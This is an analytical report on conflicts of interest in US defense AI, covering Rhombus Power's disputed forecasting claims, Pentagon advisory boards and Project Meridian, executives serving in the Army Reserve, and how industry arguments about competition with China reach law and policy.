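Rhombus's best-known claim is that it predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Roy said the system had forecast the attack "months in advance almost to the day". In a letter to Ukraine's defense minister, he described the forecast as "accurate within 12 hours". According to The New Republic in 2025, the company tracked troop movements and soldiers' spending, then predicted the date to within a day, with 80 percent certainty.

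These versions could all describe a series of forecasts that became more precise as the invasion approached. To check this, an outsider would need the dated forecasts, including any that named a different day. The US government was also warning publicly of an attack before the invasion. Flournoy's article credits AI with helping intelligence analysts see it coming months ahead, but names no company. A good forecast from Rhombus would have been impressive, but it would not show that the company saw something the government had missed.

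Roy has also said that Ambient made roughly 32,000 predictions in 2023 and that about 25,000 of them, or 78 percent, were accurate. Whether 78 percent is good depends on what the system was predicting. If a country tests missiles on 30 days of the year, someone who predicts "no test tomorrow" every day will be right 92 percent of the time and will never warn of a test. A useful score would compare Ambient with a simple rule like this one and count missed events and false alarms separately.

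The number of predictions also makes the Ukraine example harder to judge. A system that produces tens of thousands of forecasts a year will probably get some strikingly right, and the company can choose which ones to put in its sales pitch.

POGO concluded from military assessments, emails, and interviews with officials and former employees that Rhombus often failed to deliver what it advertised. The military assessments deserve the most weight because the assessors worked for the military, which would have benefited if the software had given good warnings. Former employees may know more about how the software worked, but some may have grievances.

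Rhombus officials told Politico that the company had helped ease a crisis between India and Pakistan by showing that some Pakistani military activity was not preparation to use nuclear arms, though it might have looked that way. That would be a valuable use of the software, but the account comes from the company.

In the summer of 2026, a former Rhombus vice president sued the company, accusing it of failing to report foreign contacts and of mishandling classified information to "falsely inflate" the abilities of products it sold overseas. Those products were supposed to rely on open-source intelligence, which is information anyone can legally gather, such as news reports and commercial satellite images. If secret information had improved the results, foreign buyers would have overestimated what the software could do with public data.

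A Rhombus spokesperson told POGO that an outside law firm had investigated the former vice president's allegations and found no evidence to corroborate them. The allegations come from a complaint, which gives only one side's case. They also concern foreign sales, so even if a court upheld them, that would not establish whether the software disappointed American commands.

### What the $200 million contract was for

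In September 2025 Rhombus won an Air Force contract worth up to $200 million. POGO mentions it among the company's successes and says the "charm offensive" appears to have helped Rhombus stand out among many competitors. The contract's details make it a poor test of that idea.

The Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*, describes a tool for planning and budgeting. The buyer was the Air Force, so this was not the SOCOM money Roy had asked Flournoy to help with, and the work is much closer to Guardian than to the disputed predictions. The $200 million is the most the Air Force can spend by September 2030. It committed $2,500 on the day of the award.

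Spending could still approach the ceiling despite the small opening sum. Rhombus had held an earlier other transaction agreement with the Air Force since September 2020, also with a $200 million ceiling, and the Air Force committed about $146 million under it, according to the contract database entry in Federal Compass' *Air Force Award*. In June 2025 a Rhombus executive told The New Republic that the company was in talks to extend its arrangement for another five years.

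The dates weaken the case that famous advisers won Rhombus this business. The first agreement came more than a year before the invasion of Ukraine and about three years before McChrystal and Flournoy praised the company in print, so neither the celebrated forecast nor the articles can explain it. The planning software also had official support. The Defense Innovation Unit moved it from trial into use at several parts of the Pentagon in 2020, according to the unit's catalog entry, *Quantitative Augmentation of Enterprise-Level Decision Making*. By 2025 the Air Force had five years' experience with Rhombus, and buyers often stay with a supplier they already know.

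An adviser might still have helped behind the scenes in 2020 or reassured the Air Force in 2025. The Pentagon said the new contract was awarded through competition under an open call for small businesses. It gave the number of bidders for many other contracts announced the same day but not for this one, so the announcement doesn't show how strong the competition was. Better evidence of whether advisers had influence would be the Air Force's evaluation of the bids, or a message from an adviser followed by a change in what the evaluators recommended.

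Rhombus has also won a multiyear foreign military sale financed by American taxpayers, and it has worked on classified programs. Each award would need to be checked separately.

### Other known clients

Rhombus may not be typical of the companies that advisory firms help. Reporters are more likely to cover a company with disappointed buyers and departing employees than one whose software worked and whose contract went through smoothly. One case also can't show how often a chief executive asks an adviser to call a commander.

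Few other AI companies have been publicly linked to WestExec or Flournoy. Their ties differ, and being a client of the firm is not the same as being advised personally by one of its partners.

| Company | What it does | Known tie |
|---|---|---|
| Rhombus Power | Budget planning and prediction software | WestExec helped with its pitch; Flournoy was an adviser |
| Palantir | Data analysis software | WestExec client until after the 2024 election |
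| SoftBank | Technology investment | WestExec client until after the 2024 election |
| Windward | Ship tracking with AI | WestExec client, named in Guyer's 2020 reporting |
| Shield AI | AI-piloted drones | Flournoy was an adviser |
| Jigsaw | Google's in-house think tank | WestExec partner; both described it as an exchange of ideas |

Windward is an Israeli company whose software looks for suspicious behavior by ships, which is useful to navies, insurers and shipping companies. Its status as a WestExec client does not show what services it bought. It might have wanted help with the Pentagon or with civilian customers.

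Much less is public about the AI clients of rival firms, including Clarion Strategies. Two senators asked Lloyd Austin to publish Clarion's client list. The best-known clients of the older firms, such as Coca-Cola at Kissinger Associates, have little to do with defense technology.

WestExec may feature prominently in accounts of defense AI partly because several of its advisers returned to government in the Biden administration and had to file financial disclosure forms, which gave reporters a place to start. Firms whose advisers stay in private business leave no such record, and they could be doing as much work for AI companies without outsiders knowing.

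## Which government advisers have money in the companies they advise on?

Company executives and other outsiders can help shape what the Pentagon does while keeping their jobs, clients and shares. Some advise the government for a few days a year, usually as special government employees, who are part-time or temporary federal advisers who face lighter ethics rules than full-time staff. Many sit on federal advisory committees, panels of outside members that must follow a 1972 law on open meetings and balanced membership.

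Among current advisers, the investor Marc Andreessen has the widest known range of holdings in defense AI. Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, who each helped found a military contractor, are leading a Pentagon study of future weapons. The Pentagon and its critics disagree about whether the advisory committee law applies to that study.

### The Defense Policy Board

The Defense Policy Board has advised the Pentagon's civilian leaders since 1985 on strategy, the size and shape of the armed forces, and modernization. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed its members in April 2025, writing that the department needed "fresh thinking to drive bold changes". He named new members in June 2026. They serve without pay, according to NOTUS's *Hegseth Stocks Defense Policy Board With Trump Allies Following Purge* (2026).

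The announcement from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, lists 15 people on the board, not 13 as The Next Web's *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon’s board, and the old line blurs* reported. They are the chair, the former trade representative Robert Lighthizer; the vice chair, the former Republican senator Norm Coleman; and 13 other members.

Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, holds stakes in Anduril, Shield AI, Skydio and Saronic, which make autonomous weapons, drones and unmanned boats. All four have Pentagon contracts. The firm has also invested in OpenAI and SpaceX. Partners in a venture firm keep a share of the profits on the money they invest for others, so Andreessen gains when these companies rise in value. Investors valued Anduril at $61 billion in its latest funding round, which followed a $20 billion Army agreement in March.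 Outsiders can't tell how much Andreessen would gain, because board members file their financial disclosures confidentially.

At least eight of the Pentagon advisory board's 15 members have close ties to the defense industry or foreign governments, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Half of new Pentagon advisory board works for military industry*. These ties vary widely in kind.

| Member | Tie | Known stake in military AI? |
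|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz | Yes, through the firm's holdings |
| Theo Wold | Senior counselor at Palantir | Yes, as an employee |
| Blake Masters | Former executive at Peter Thiel's investment organization; invests in and advises start-ups | Possible; the start-ups are unnamed |
| Christopher Williams | Runs a consultancy for clients from prime contractors to venture-backed start-ups | Possible, through clients |
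| Michael Pillsbury | Senior fellow at American Global Strategies, an advisory firm | Possible, through the firm's clients |
| Tom Feddo | Founder of the consultancy Rubicon Advisors | Unclear |
| Mike Garcia | Former congressman and Raytheon executive | Past job |
| Norm Coleman | Lobbyist for Saudi Arabia | No; the tie is to a government |

Only Andreessen and Wold have a clear current interest in named companies that sell AI to the military. Another member, Daniel McCarthy, is a magazine editor who said there was "no reason" for the United States to join last year's 12-day war with Iran. With members like McCarthy, the board is unlikely to be united in support of weapons makers, though Andreessen may still have more influence than others on drones.

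Boards under earlier presidents had similar ties. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, found in 2003 that nine of the 30 members of George W. Bush's board had links to companies that had won more than $76 billion in defense contracts over two years. That is a smaller share than eight of 15, but the newer count also includes consultants and a foreign lobbyist. Williams sat on the Bush board too, and his firm won contracts with Boeing and Northrop Grumman during that time, though the timing doesn't show that his seat brought in the business.

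Under President Biden, Michael Bloomberg chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advised on commercial technology. Its members included Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture firm Greylock and co-founder of Inflection AI, and Mac Thornberry, a former Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee who sat on the board of the training company CAE, according to GovConWire's *DOD announces 7 new members of Defense Innovation Board*. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that board to merge with the Defense Science Board, according to the Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026).

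Policy board members must step back from particular matters that affect their own investments. The Next Web asks whether Andreessen would have to do this so often that he would have little left to advise on. It seems more likely that he would have to do it too rarely. A discussion of whether the military should buy fewer manned aircraft and more drones could affect the value of several of the firm's companies, but it may be too broad to count as a particular matter. The Next Web found no sign that Andreessen had done anything improper and called the appointment "entirely above board". Neither The Next Web nor Responsible Statecraft quotes a response from him.

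### Project Meridian

Hegseth announced Project Meridian on September 30, 2026. It will identify the weapons and technologies that troops will need in future wars and propose ways of developing, testing and fielding them. The fields it covers will include AI, autonomy, robotics, directed energy (such as lasers) and biotechnology. Musk, the head of SpaceX, will direct it with Anduril co-founder Luckey and former Republican House speaker Newt Gingrich. Their findings are due on January 28, 2027, in a public report with a classified annex, according to *Project Meridian* (Stanciuc, 2026).

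Hegseth said the project was "not about developing new strategies or new policies" but about capabilities the military must master. That focus makes the conflict of interest more serious, because a list of needed capabilities leads to purchases much more directly than a strategy would. The Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced in the same speech, could buy what Musk and Luckey recommend. It will have its own budget and purchasing powers and is due to open by October 2027.

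Turse (2026), in *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*, wrote that the project puts contractors and weapons merchants in charge of planning the military's future. One former defense official questioned the department's competence rather than its ethics, asking how it could plan future wars when it had not planned the current war in Iran.

Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), Public Citizen and POGO, three watchdog groups, sued the department on November 2. In their *Complaint* (2026), they argue that Meridian is an advisory committee operating illegally, without the charter, open meetings and balanced membership that the 1972 law requires. The project had already held at least two meetings. POGO, which investigated Rhombus Power, is therefore a party to this dispute. In *Lawsuit says Pentagon's future warfare panel lacks transparency and balance*, Terrill (2026)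 reports the groups' broader argument that defense executives should not be shaping the Pentagon's future priorities.

The 1972 law applies to panels that an agency establishes or uses, so the legal question is who runs the project. In *Food Chemical News v. Young* (1990), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the law did not cover a panel a contractor had assembled for the Food and Drug Administration, because the contractor managed it. The Pentagon commissioned Meridian through MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, and appears to be relying on a similar distinction. In Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026), Scott Amey of POGO objected that the department was presenting the project as "some kind of contractor-like service" and that this did not match Hegseth's memo.

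The memo helps the groups' case because in it Hegseth set the task and the deadline, and told the armed services to be ready to connect their own research to the project. The department's case would be stronger if MITRE chooses the experts, runs the meetings and writes the report.

On ethics, the department says MITRE applies conflict-of-interest safeguards, according to The Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026). Their value depends on the details, such as whether Luckey can take part when the team discusses drones. If he can't, the project loses much of the expertise it recruited him for. If he can, the safeguard consists mostly of disclosure to MITRE. Someone who works for MITRE rather than the government may also fall outside the criminal conflict-of-interest law that binds special government employees, so the dispute over the project's status could affect whether that law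 covers its members.

On November 17 the groups asked the court to halt the project and preserve its records, according to CREW's *Watchdogs seek ruling to halt Pentagon panel stacked with defense industry insiders* (2026). The study lasts only 120 days, so a ruling in their favor after January might still release documents but would come too late for anyone to attend the meetings.

### Executives in uniform

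Four technology executives joined a new Army Reserve unit, Detachment 201, as officers in 2025. They were Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's head of product; Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI who was advising the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. They became lieutenant colonels without basic training and serve about 120 hours a year, some of it remotely, according to Computer Weekly's *Silicon Valley execs sworn in to US Army reserves specialist unit*.

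Brynt Parmeter, the Pentagon's first chief talent officer, led the creation of the unit after meeting Sankar at a conference in early 2024, during the Biden administration. Parmeter wanted technologists to be able to serve without leaving their jobs, which creates an ethical difficulty when their employers do business with the military. Palantir had Army contracts for AI systems, OpenAI had recently won a $200 million Pentagon contract, and Meta was building military headsets with Anduril. Thinking Machines Lab had no military contracts.

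The Army said there was no conflict of interest, because the four would have no say in which contracts it signs. This doesn't address the objection of the journalist Steven Levy, who wrote in Wired that their employers would benefit from what they learned inside the Army. An executive who knows which problems frustrate commanders can steer a product toward those problems years before a contract competition opens. Evidence that this has happened would be in product plans and meeting notes, if anywhere.

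Weil told Wired that wearing the same uniform as the troops makes a difference when working with them, compared with being a contractor. That is a fair argument for the unit, since soldiers may be more candid with a fellow officer, but the shared uniform is also a reason to worry. Sophia Goodfriend, an anthropologist who studies military AI, said it gets harder to judge how well such systems work when executives of the companies that make them hold senior military roles.

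### Lobbying and advising at the same time

Chris Vieson, a lobbyist for Saronic, joined the National Commission on the Future of the Navy in 2026, as it prepared to consider wider use of unmanned systems. Saronic pays Vieson to lobby, so Vieson has a financial tie to the company with or without owning shares. Vieson also represents the boat builder Whiskey Project Group. Andreessen, an investor in Saronic, sits on the Defense Policy Board. Responsible Statecraft quotes no reply from Vieson.

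The Navy's 2022 plan called for about 150 large unmanned vessels at a time when Saronic barely existed, so a recommendation for more unmanned boats would not by itself be evidence of Vieson's influence. A recommendation that favored small boats like Saronic's over those larger ones would be stronger evidence, especially if commission staff had advised against it.

A biography on the Export-Import Bank's website lists Linda Lourie, a lawyer who had worked on technology security in the Biden White House, as both a senior adviser to WestExec and a consultant to the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital. That office uses government loans and guarantees to draw private investors into technologies the military needs. The biography is undated, but it calls the office new, and the Pentagon created the office in December 2022. The two roles overlapped at some point, probably around 2023, though it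 is unclear for how long.

Lourie also ran her own consultancy and specialized in advising start-ups, hedge funds and venture firms on Washington. Some of those clients could be the kind of business the office wants to attract. Her biography doesn't describe her duties at the office or mention any deal on which she worked for both the office and a client, and the office did not invite loan applications until 2024. She may have given the office legal advice that didn't concern any individual company. Checking for a conflict would require her government contract, her client list and a record of any recusals.

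### The AI commission of 2018 to 2021

All these advisers have recent roles, and little of their advice is public, but the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence left a much fuller record. Congress created it in 2018 to recommend how the United States should develop AI for defense. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, who had launched Project Maven and then joined WestExec, was vice chairman. The 15 members included Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business; Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle; and researchers from Microsoft and Google. Members of Congress from both parties chose most of them.

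Schmidt was still on the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, when the commission began work, and he kept a large shareholding. CNBC reported in 2022 that he and entities connected to him made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman. Many of these came from venture funds he had helped finance, so he may not have picked the companies himself. CNBC found no sign that he broke the rules, and a spokesperson said he had followed all of them.

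The commission met in private at first. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, sued in September 2019 for its records and access to its meetings. Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that December that the commission was a government agency and therefore subject to the Freedom of Information Act. Government lawyers then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee. McFadden rejected that argument in June 2020, and from then on the commission had to hold open meetings and publish its records.

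The open-meetings ruling took about nine months, and by then the commission had already delivered an interim report. Its final report was still nine months away, in March 2021, so the public could follow the later stages of its work. A new lawsuit that took as long would outlast Project Meridian. The rulings are only a partial guide to that lawsuit, because nobody disputed that Congress had created the commission, whereas the Pentagon's defense of Meridian depends on MITRE's role.

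### Do the panels only advise?

Supporters of these arrangements say that the expertise is in industry. According to The Next Web, they argue that the Pentagon spent decades buying overpriced equipment from a shrinking group of contractors while start-ups moved ahead in drones and AI, so it should listen to the people who funded those start-ups. Sankar similarly wrote in a Free Press article that the people behind America's technical dominance are "too often absent from the rooms" where officials decide on national security.

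An official who has never built an AI system needs to talk to people who have. But the Pentagon could get much of this knowledge from university researchers, government laboratories, or engineers who have sold their shares, though some of the best people would refuse to sell. It could also invite a company to give evidence without giving its founder a seat on an advisory board. The case for a seat is strongest when the knowledge is recent and hard to find elsewhere, as with training the largest AI models. It is weaker for broad questions, such as how to divide a budget between ships and drones.

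The AI commission's proposals often reached Congress as draft legislation, so the other defense, that panels only advise, was only partly true of it. How many proposals became law depends on whether partial adoption counts, but at least three were in the defense authorization act for 2021. The act had the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center report directly to the deputy defense secretary, gave the center's director power to sign contracts, and set up a task force to plan a shared national computing resource for AI researchers.

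Cloud companies could expect business from a national computing resource, and four of the biggest had people on the commission. University researchers also wanted it, because they could not afford the computing power that companies had. The commission might well have proposed it without Jassy or Catz. The proposal matched the members' interests, but this does not show that those interests led the commission to support it.

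Congress also turned down or ignored many of the commission's proposals. Citing competition with China, the commission wanted civilian spending on AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Under that plan the government would have spent $8 billion in 2024, but it spent roughly $3 billion. The shortfall is some evidence that the commission's corporate members did not have great power over lawmakers.

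Panels full of technology executives did not always ask for fewer rules. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, which Schmidt also chaired at the time, proposed ethical principles for military AI, including that people should be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The Pentagon adopted them in 2020. But the principles were so broad that a supplier could accept them at little cost, so they are weak evidence that the board's members put safety ahead of sales.

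Similar checks aren't yet possible for the newer panels, since the Defense Policy Board gives its advice in private and the Army has not published what the officers of Detachment 201 recommended. Project Meridian should be easier to assess because readers can compare its January report with the armed services' own research on future warfare. If Musk and Luckey favor satellites, rockets and drones much more than the services' researchers did, and give no technical reason, that would be better evidence of self-interest than their shareholdings. The comparison will be harder if the main recommendations are in the classified annex.

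## Do these ties shape how the threat from rivals is described?

Project Meridian's January recommendations will depend on an assessment of what China and other rivals can do. For years, people who work or invest in defense AI have told Washington that China may win a race in military technology, and that the United States could lose mainly because of slow buying and heavy regulation. Later laws and official speeches contain some of the same phrases and proposals. But Pentagon leaders were making much of the same argument before Palantir or Anduril existed, and many analysts outside the industry also worry about China. The industry's interests show more clearly in the remedies it proposes than in its account of the threat.

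### The case that America is losing

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by Eric Schmidt and Robert Work, gave the best-known official version of the argument in March 2021. According to Marine Corps Times (2021), the commission said in its final report that China "possesses the might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI, and would probably do so within a decade if Washington did not act. The forecast is hard to test, because if China hasn't taken the lead by 2031, the commission's supporters can say that Washington acted in time.

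In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which opens the report, Schmidt and Work wrote that America "is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They considered China an equal in many areas of AI and a leader in some. They said the biggest obstacle to the government's use of AI was a shortage of skilled people, and they asked for $40 billion for research and perhaps $35 billion for chip factories. They also worried that only a few big companies and powerful states could afford the biggest breakthroughs, a concern that a lobbyist for big technology companies would not raise.

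Christian Brose published *The Kill Chain* in 2020, two years after leaving the Senate staff. He argued that the military had spent decades buying better versions of the same weapons and needed high-tech warfare to guard against conflict with China. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the book describes troops copying information by hand from one machine to another.

In December 2024, Brose made a broader case to a House committee on China as Anduril's chief strategy officer. Brose (2024), in *Opening Statement of Christian Brose*, said war games suggested that the United States would run out of critical munitions in less than a week of war with China, which by one estimate has more than 200 times the shipbuilding capacity of the United States. He blamed complicated weapon designs, contracts that pass extra costs on to taxpayers, and "slow, onerous verification, certification,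 and testing burdens". He proposed mass-producing autonomous vehicles and weapons alongside traditional ones, and told the committee that Anduril was doing this.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, went further in *The Defense Reformation*, an essay of 18 theses published in October 2024. He wrote that the West had "empirically lost deterrence" and that the country was in an undeclared state of emergency. He mainly blamed the Pentagon's position as the only buyer of weapons, a monopsony, and argued that its rules had driven away companies that also sell to ordinary customers. By his figures, defense specialists received 6 percent of spending on major weapons before the Berlin Wall fell and receive 86 percent now.

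Other companies have made similar complaints. In 2022 Anduril published a policy paper, *Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy*, that traced the problem to budgeting rules from the 1960s, according to Acquisition Talk's *Anduril releases mission document* (2022). Andreessen Horowitz wrote of start-up founders that "the current system locks them out".

The warnings are equally urgent throughout, but the problems they emphasize changed. In 2021 the commission emphasized talent and research. By 2024 the company executives were emphasizing production and purchasing rules, where reform would help their employers most directly. The war in Ukraine could explain much of this shift, since it used up weapons far faster than factories could replace them.

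### From the commission to law: "AI-ready" by 2025

AI readiness is the clearest case of an idea moving from one of these texts into policy. Schmidt and Work wrote that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies must be "AI-ready" by 2025. Later in 2021, two members of the House Armed Services Committee, the Democrat Jim Langevin and the Republican Elise Stefanik, added nearly a dozen of the commission's recommendations to the committee's defense bill. These included readiness goals, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC’s FY ‘22 NDAA*.

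Section 247 of the final act, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*, also required the defense secretary to report to Congress every year for two years on each of the commission's recommendations that concerned the department. The department could reject recommendations, but the secretary had to explain each rejection and give a timeline for each recommendation it accepted.

The Pentagon did make a plan to become "AI ready" by 2025. However, DefenseScoop reported that GAO auditors found the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs needed AI skills. The Pentagon had adopted the slogan but was behind on the staffing work that the commission considered most important.

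A former commission spokesperson told The Batch (*U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*, 2021) that lawmakers had put 19 of the commission's recommendations into the previous year's defense act, including money for civilian research. This is clearly influence, and Congress had asked for it by creating the commission. It is much harder to tell whether the members with company jobs proposed the recommendations that lawmakers adopted, because the commission also included researchers and former officials. Outsiders would need its drafts and internal comments to know who proposed what.

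### From Palantir to the Pentagon: "the person is the program"

Sankar argues that "the person is the program", meaning that great military projects had one leader who saw them through, such as Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear reactors for more than 30 years. Sankar thinks officers who change jobs every two or three years never learn enough.

On January 28, 2025, Sankar testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee and attached the whole essay to his statement. That November, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that each portfolio of related programs would have one accountable official, who would stay in the job longer than their predecessors. In January 2026, the Pentagon's AI strategy gave each of seven projects a single leader. In *The Last Supper Is Over*, Sankar (2026) wrote that the strategy "acknowledges that 'the person is the program.'"

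The link between Sankar and Hegseth is missing. Sankar himself connected the strategy to his own phrase. Rev's transcript, *Hegseth at National War College*, shows that Hegseth's slogan in the November speech was the older "personnel is policy". He credited President Trump's executive orders and Congress for the changes, and said many of the changes were "the direct result" of talks with lawmakers.

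Congress may be the link between Sankar and Hegseth. Senator Roger Wicker, the committee's senior Republican, published a plan to overhaul Pentagon buying on December 19, 2024, seven weeks after Sankar's essay (Office of Senator Roger Wicker, *Senator Wicker Announces Pentagon Reform and Innovation Proposal*, 2024). Hegseth endorsed the plan in January, Sankar praised it at the hearing that month, and Hegseth thanked Wicker in November. According to Defense Daily's *Wicker Bill Has Provisions Favoring Non-Traditional Defense Companies*, the accompanying bill could favor companies such as Palantir, Anduril and SpaceX over the prime contractors.

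Sankar's essay appeared only seven weeks before Wicker proposed what he called the most comprehensive budgeting and purchasing reforms in decades, so Wicker's staff had probably begun work before the essay came out. They may still have spoken to Palantir earlier, and meeting records could show whether they did.

Several of Sankar's proposals resemble what Hegseth announced, and most of them have older roots.

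| Sankar's proposal, October 2024 | Hegseth's announcement, November 2025 | Older source |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce the law that favors commercial products | Commercial products become the default | A law that President Clinton signed |
| Keep program leaders in their jobs longer | Longer tenures for the officials who run portfolios | Rickover's career in the Navy |
| Stop fixing detailed requirements in advance | Cancellation of the system for approving joint requirements | Robert Gates went around the system as defense secretary to buy armored vehicles |
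| Move money within two months instead of two years | Officials can shift money within a portfolio | An earlier commission on budget reform |
| Give the military's commands their own budgets | A board led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs ties money to priorities | No clear match |

Palantir's interest is plainest in the first row. The company sued the Army in 2016 under the commercial products law to win a contract. Sankar calls that law the most violated in the country. If the government obeyed the law more strictly, it would probably buy more from Palantir, though it might also save money by not building software it could buy.

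### Similar wording, different origins

Similar wording can be misleading evidence of borrowing. Sankar told senators in January 2025 that the Pentagon's five-year plans resembled those of countries America had defeated. In November, Hegseth opened a speech by describing the Pentagon bureaucracy as an adversary that governs "by dictating in five-year plans". He then told the audience that he had been repeating, almost word for word, a speech that Donald Rumsfeld gave as defense secretary on September 10, 2001, before Palantir existed.

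The "arsenal of democracy" is another shared phrase. Anduril co-founder Schimpf (2023) used the company's version of it in House testimony, and the House committee on China used it in the title of the hearing where Brose spoke. SCSP's *Memorandum for President Trump on the Defense Transition* combined it with a comparison to the late 1930s, and Hegseth later spoke of a "1939 moment" and an "arsenal of freedom". But Franklin Roosevelt made the phrase famous in 1940, so a speechwriter could have found it without Anduril.

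Companies also draw on officials' criticism of their own government. In War on the Rocks, an Anduril author cited a 2018 estimate by Mike Griffin, then the Pentagon's research chief, that the United States takes 16 years on average to turn an idea into a working capability, while China takes less than seven.

Other transaction agreements have a similar history. Lauren Dailey, a purchasing specialist at the Pentagon's innovation unit, had worked out how to use them to buy software before Schmidt praised the Pentagon's use of them to a House committee in 2018. Schmidt recommended them as chair of the Defense Innovation Board in 2019, Sankar urged the Senate to encourage them in 2023, and Andreessen Horowitz promoted them in 2025. That year Hegseth made them a preferred way to buy software. The companies spread and defended a method that an official had found, and their support may have helped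 it survive.

### How the argument reaches officials

Testimony puts a company's argument in the congressional record and before the lawmakers who write the defense bill. Sankar was one of three witnesses at the January 2025 hearing, according to the Office of Senator Roger Wicker's *Chairman Wicker Leads Senate Armed Services Committee in Defense Innovation Hearing* (2025). The others were Nate Diller, who had worked for the Pentagon and the House Appropriations Committee before becoming chief executive of the manufacturer Divergent Technologies, and James Geurts, a former Navy purchasing chief. All three had useful experience, but two led companies that hoped to sell more to the military. Sankar was open about his ties, saying he was drawing on nearly two decades at Palantir.

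Lobbyists can deliver the same message in private. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists analyzed nine AI companies with Pentagon business and found that their spending on defense lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million over a decade, which is still far less than the prime contractors spend.

Op-eds are cheaper and reach more people, and readers depend on how the author is described to judge them. The Anduril article in War on the Rocks discloses the connection by referring to "my company". Op-eds can also be part of a campaign. The Navy wanted to retire several of its littoral combat ships, which it considered of little use against its main challenges. *March of the Four-Stars* (Hartung and Fisher, 2023) describes a successful campaign to save them in which several retired officers with contractor jobs took part. One of them, a captain who had worked on a contractor's team training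 the ships' crews, wrote an op-ed titled "Don't Give Up the Ship". Members of Congress also wanted to protect jobs, so the officers were not solely responsible for the outcome.

Think tanks can present a company executive under another title. Sankar is a trustee of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank that published his article *The Last Supper Is Over*. The byline described him only as a trustee, and the article praises a strategy that relies heavily on private technology companies without mentioning Palantir. Hudson's page for a 2026 event about his book identified him as both a trustee and a Palantir executive. Specialists would have known who he was, but a general reader of the article might have taken him for an independent scholar.

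Funding for think tanks, such as contractors' gifts to the Center for a New American Security under Michèle Flournoy, raises a broader question than a single author's ties. Hartung and Fisher noted that many retired four-star officers joined think tanks and advocacy groups with industry funding, but did not count these jobs as work for the arms industry.

Funding totals alone are weak evidence that donors influenced what scholars wrote. Contractors may give to think tanks that already agree with them, and a think tank that relies on their money may also drop a project that would annoy them. To separate donor influence from prior agreement, a researcher would need to compare a think tank's publications before and after a contractor began to give, and do the same for similar think tanks without such donors. Abandoned projects would be harder to find because they don't appear in the published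 record.

### Which came first, the stake or the belief?

Robert Work formed his view of the threat before he joined WestExec. As deputy defense secretary under President Obama, he developed the Third Offset Strategy, which aimed to use AI and automation to stay ahead of China and Russia. Before Anduril existed, Brose was running the Senate committee's staff when Congress made flexible contracts more useful, which suggests that he already favored faster buying.

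The same test does not work for Sankar or Schmidt, because neither has a long record of views on military technology from before he had a stake in it. Sankar has been at Palantir for most of his career, and Schmidt was on the board of Google's parent company when he began advising the Pentagon. Both could be sincere, and people often come to believe in what they sell.

Money could affect the debate even if it changed nobody's opinion. A company that hires people who already believe in an AI race with rivals gives them a salary, a staff and a reason to keep writing, and makes them more likely to testify. Someone who left government convinced that the danger was exaggerated would get fewer such offers. The same problem exists among critics, since groups that oppose military spending tend to hire people who share that view.

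China's advances are the simplest alternative explanation for the alarm. Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Out of Ammo*, an August report for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the United States no longer has enough weapons, or the factories to make them, to counter China's growing arsenal. This is close to Brose's testimony. Erin Dumbacher has some industry background, as a former director at In-Q-Tel, the nonprofit investment fund that serves the intelligence agencies. But the report is evidence that people who don't sell drones also worry about production.

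Other analysts differ from Sankar on how bad the situation is. In *The Arsenal of Democracy*, published by the Hoover Institution, Freymann and Halem (2025) judged that the United States could defeat China's military today, though on increasingly thin margins. That is a serious warning, but it falls well short of saying that deterrence has been lost. A December 2025 journal article with the same main title attributes the shrinking margin to industry's inability to produce and sustain weapons at scale, not to a failure of American innovation. Sankar told the Senate that both innovation and buying were broken.

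Sankar and outside experts also disagree about the Pentagon's power as a single buyer. According to Georgetown Law's *A Practical Policy Agenda for the U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, a single buyer can still be weak if it depends on a few suppliers, lacks technical data or can't move work to another company. On that view, replacing Lockheed Martin with Palantir would not solve the problem unless the government kept the ability to switch suppliers. Sankar dismisses most worries about this kind of dependence and says contracts can deal with them. His diagnosis here matches his employer's interest, and outside experts have a reasonable case against him.

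Ukraine is the other obvious reason for the interest in military AI. Toh and Ayoub say the war partly inspired the Pentagon's spending on drones. They also report that American start-ups' autonomous drones made many errors in Ukraine, were hard to repair and failed against fairly basic jamming. So the war supports buying cheap drones in large numbers much more than it supports buying them from any particular American company.

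Skeptics of the race account mostly question its consequences. According to The Batch, critics of the commission argue that promoting military AI could start an arms race like the nuclear one, and others warn that close ties between companies and the military could create incentives for conflict. Elke Schwarz, who studies military AI at Queen Mary University of London, argues that the Pentagon's new emphasis on speed and risk suits the investors who fund the start-ups. These are good reasons to be wary of the remedy, but they do not show that the industry has overstated China's strength. Showing that would take evidence about missiles, ships and software.

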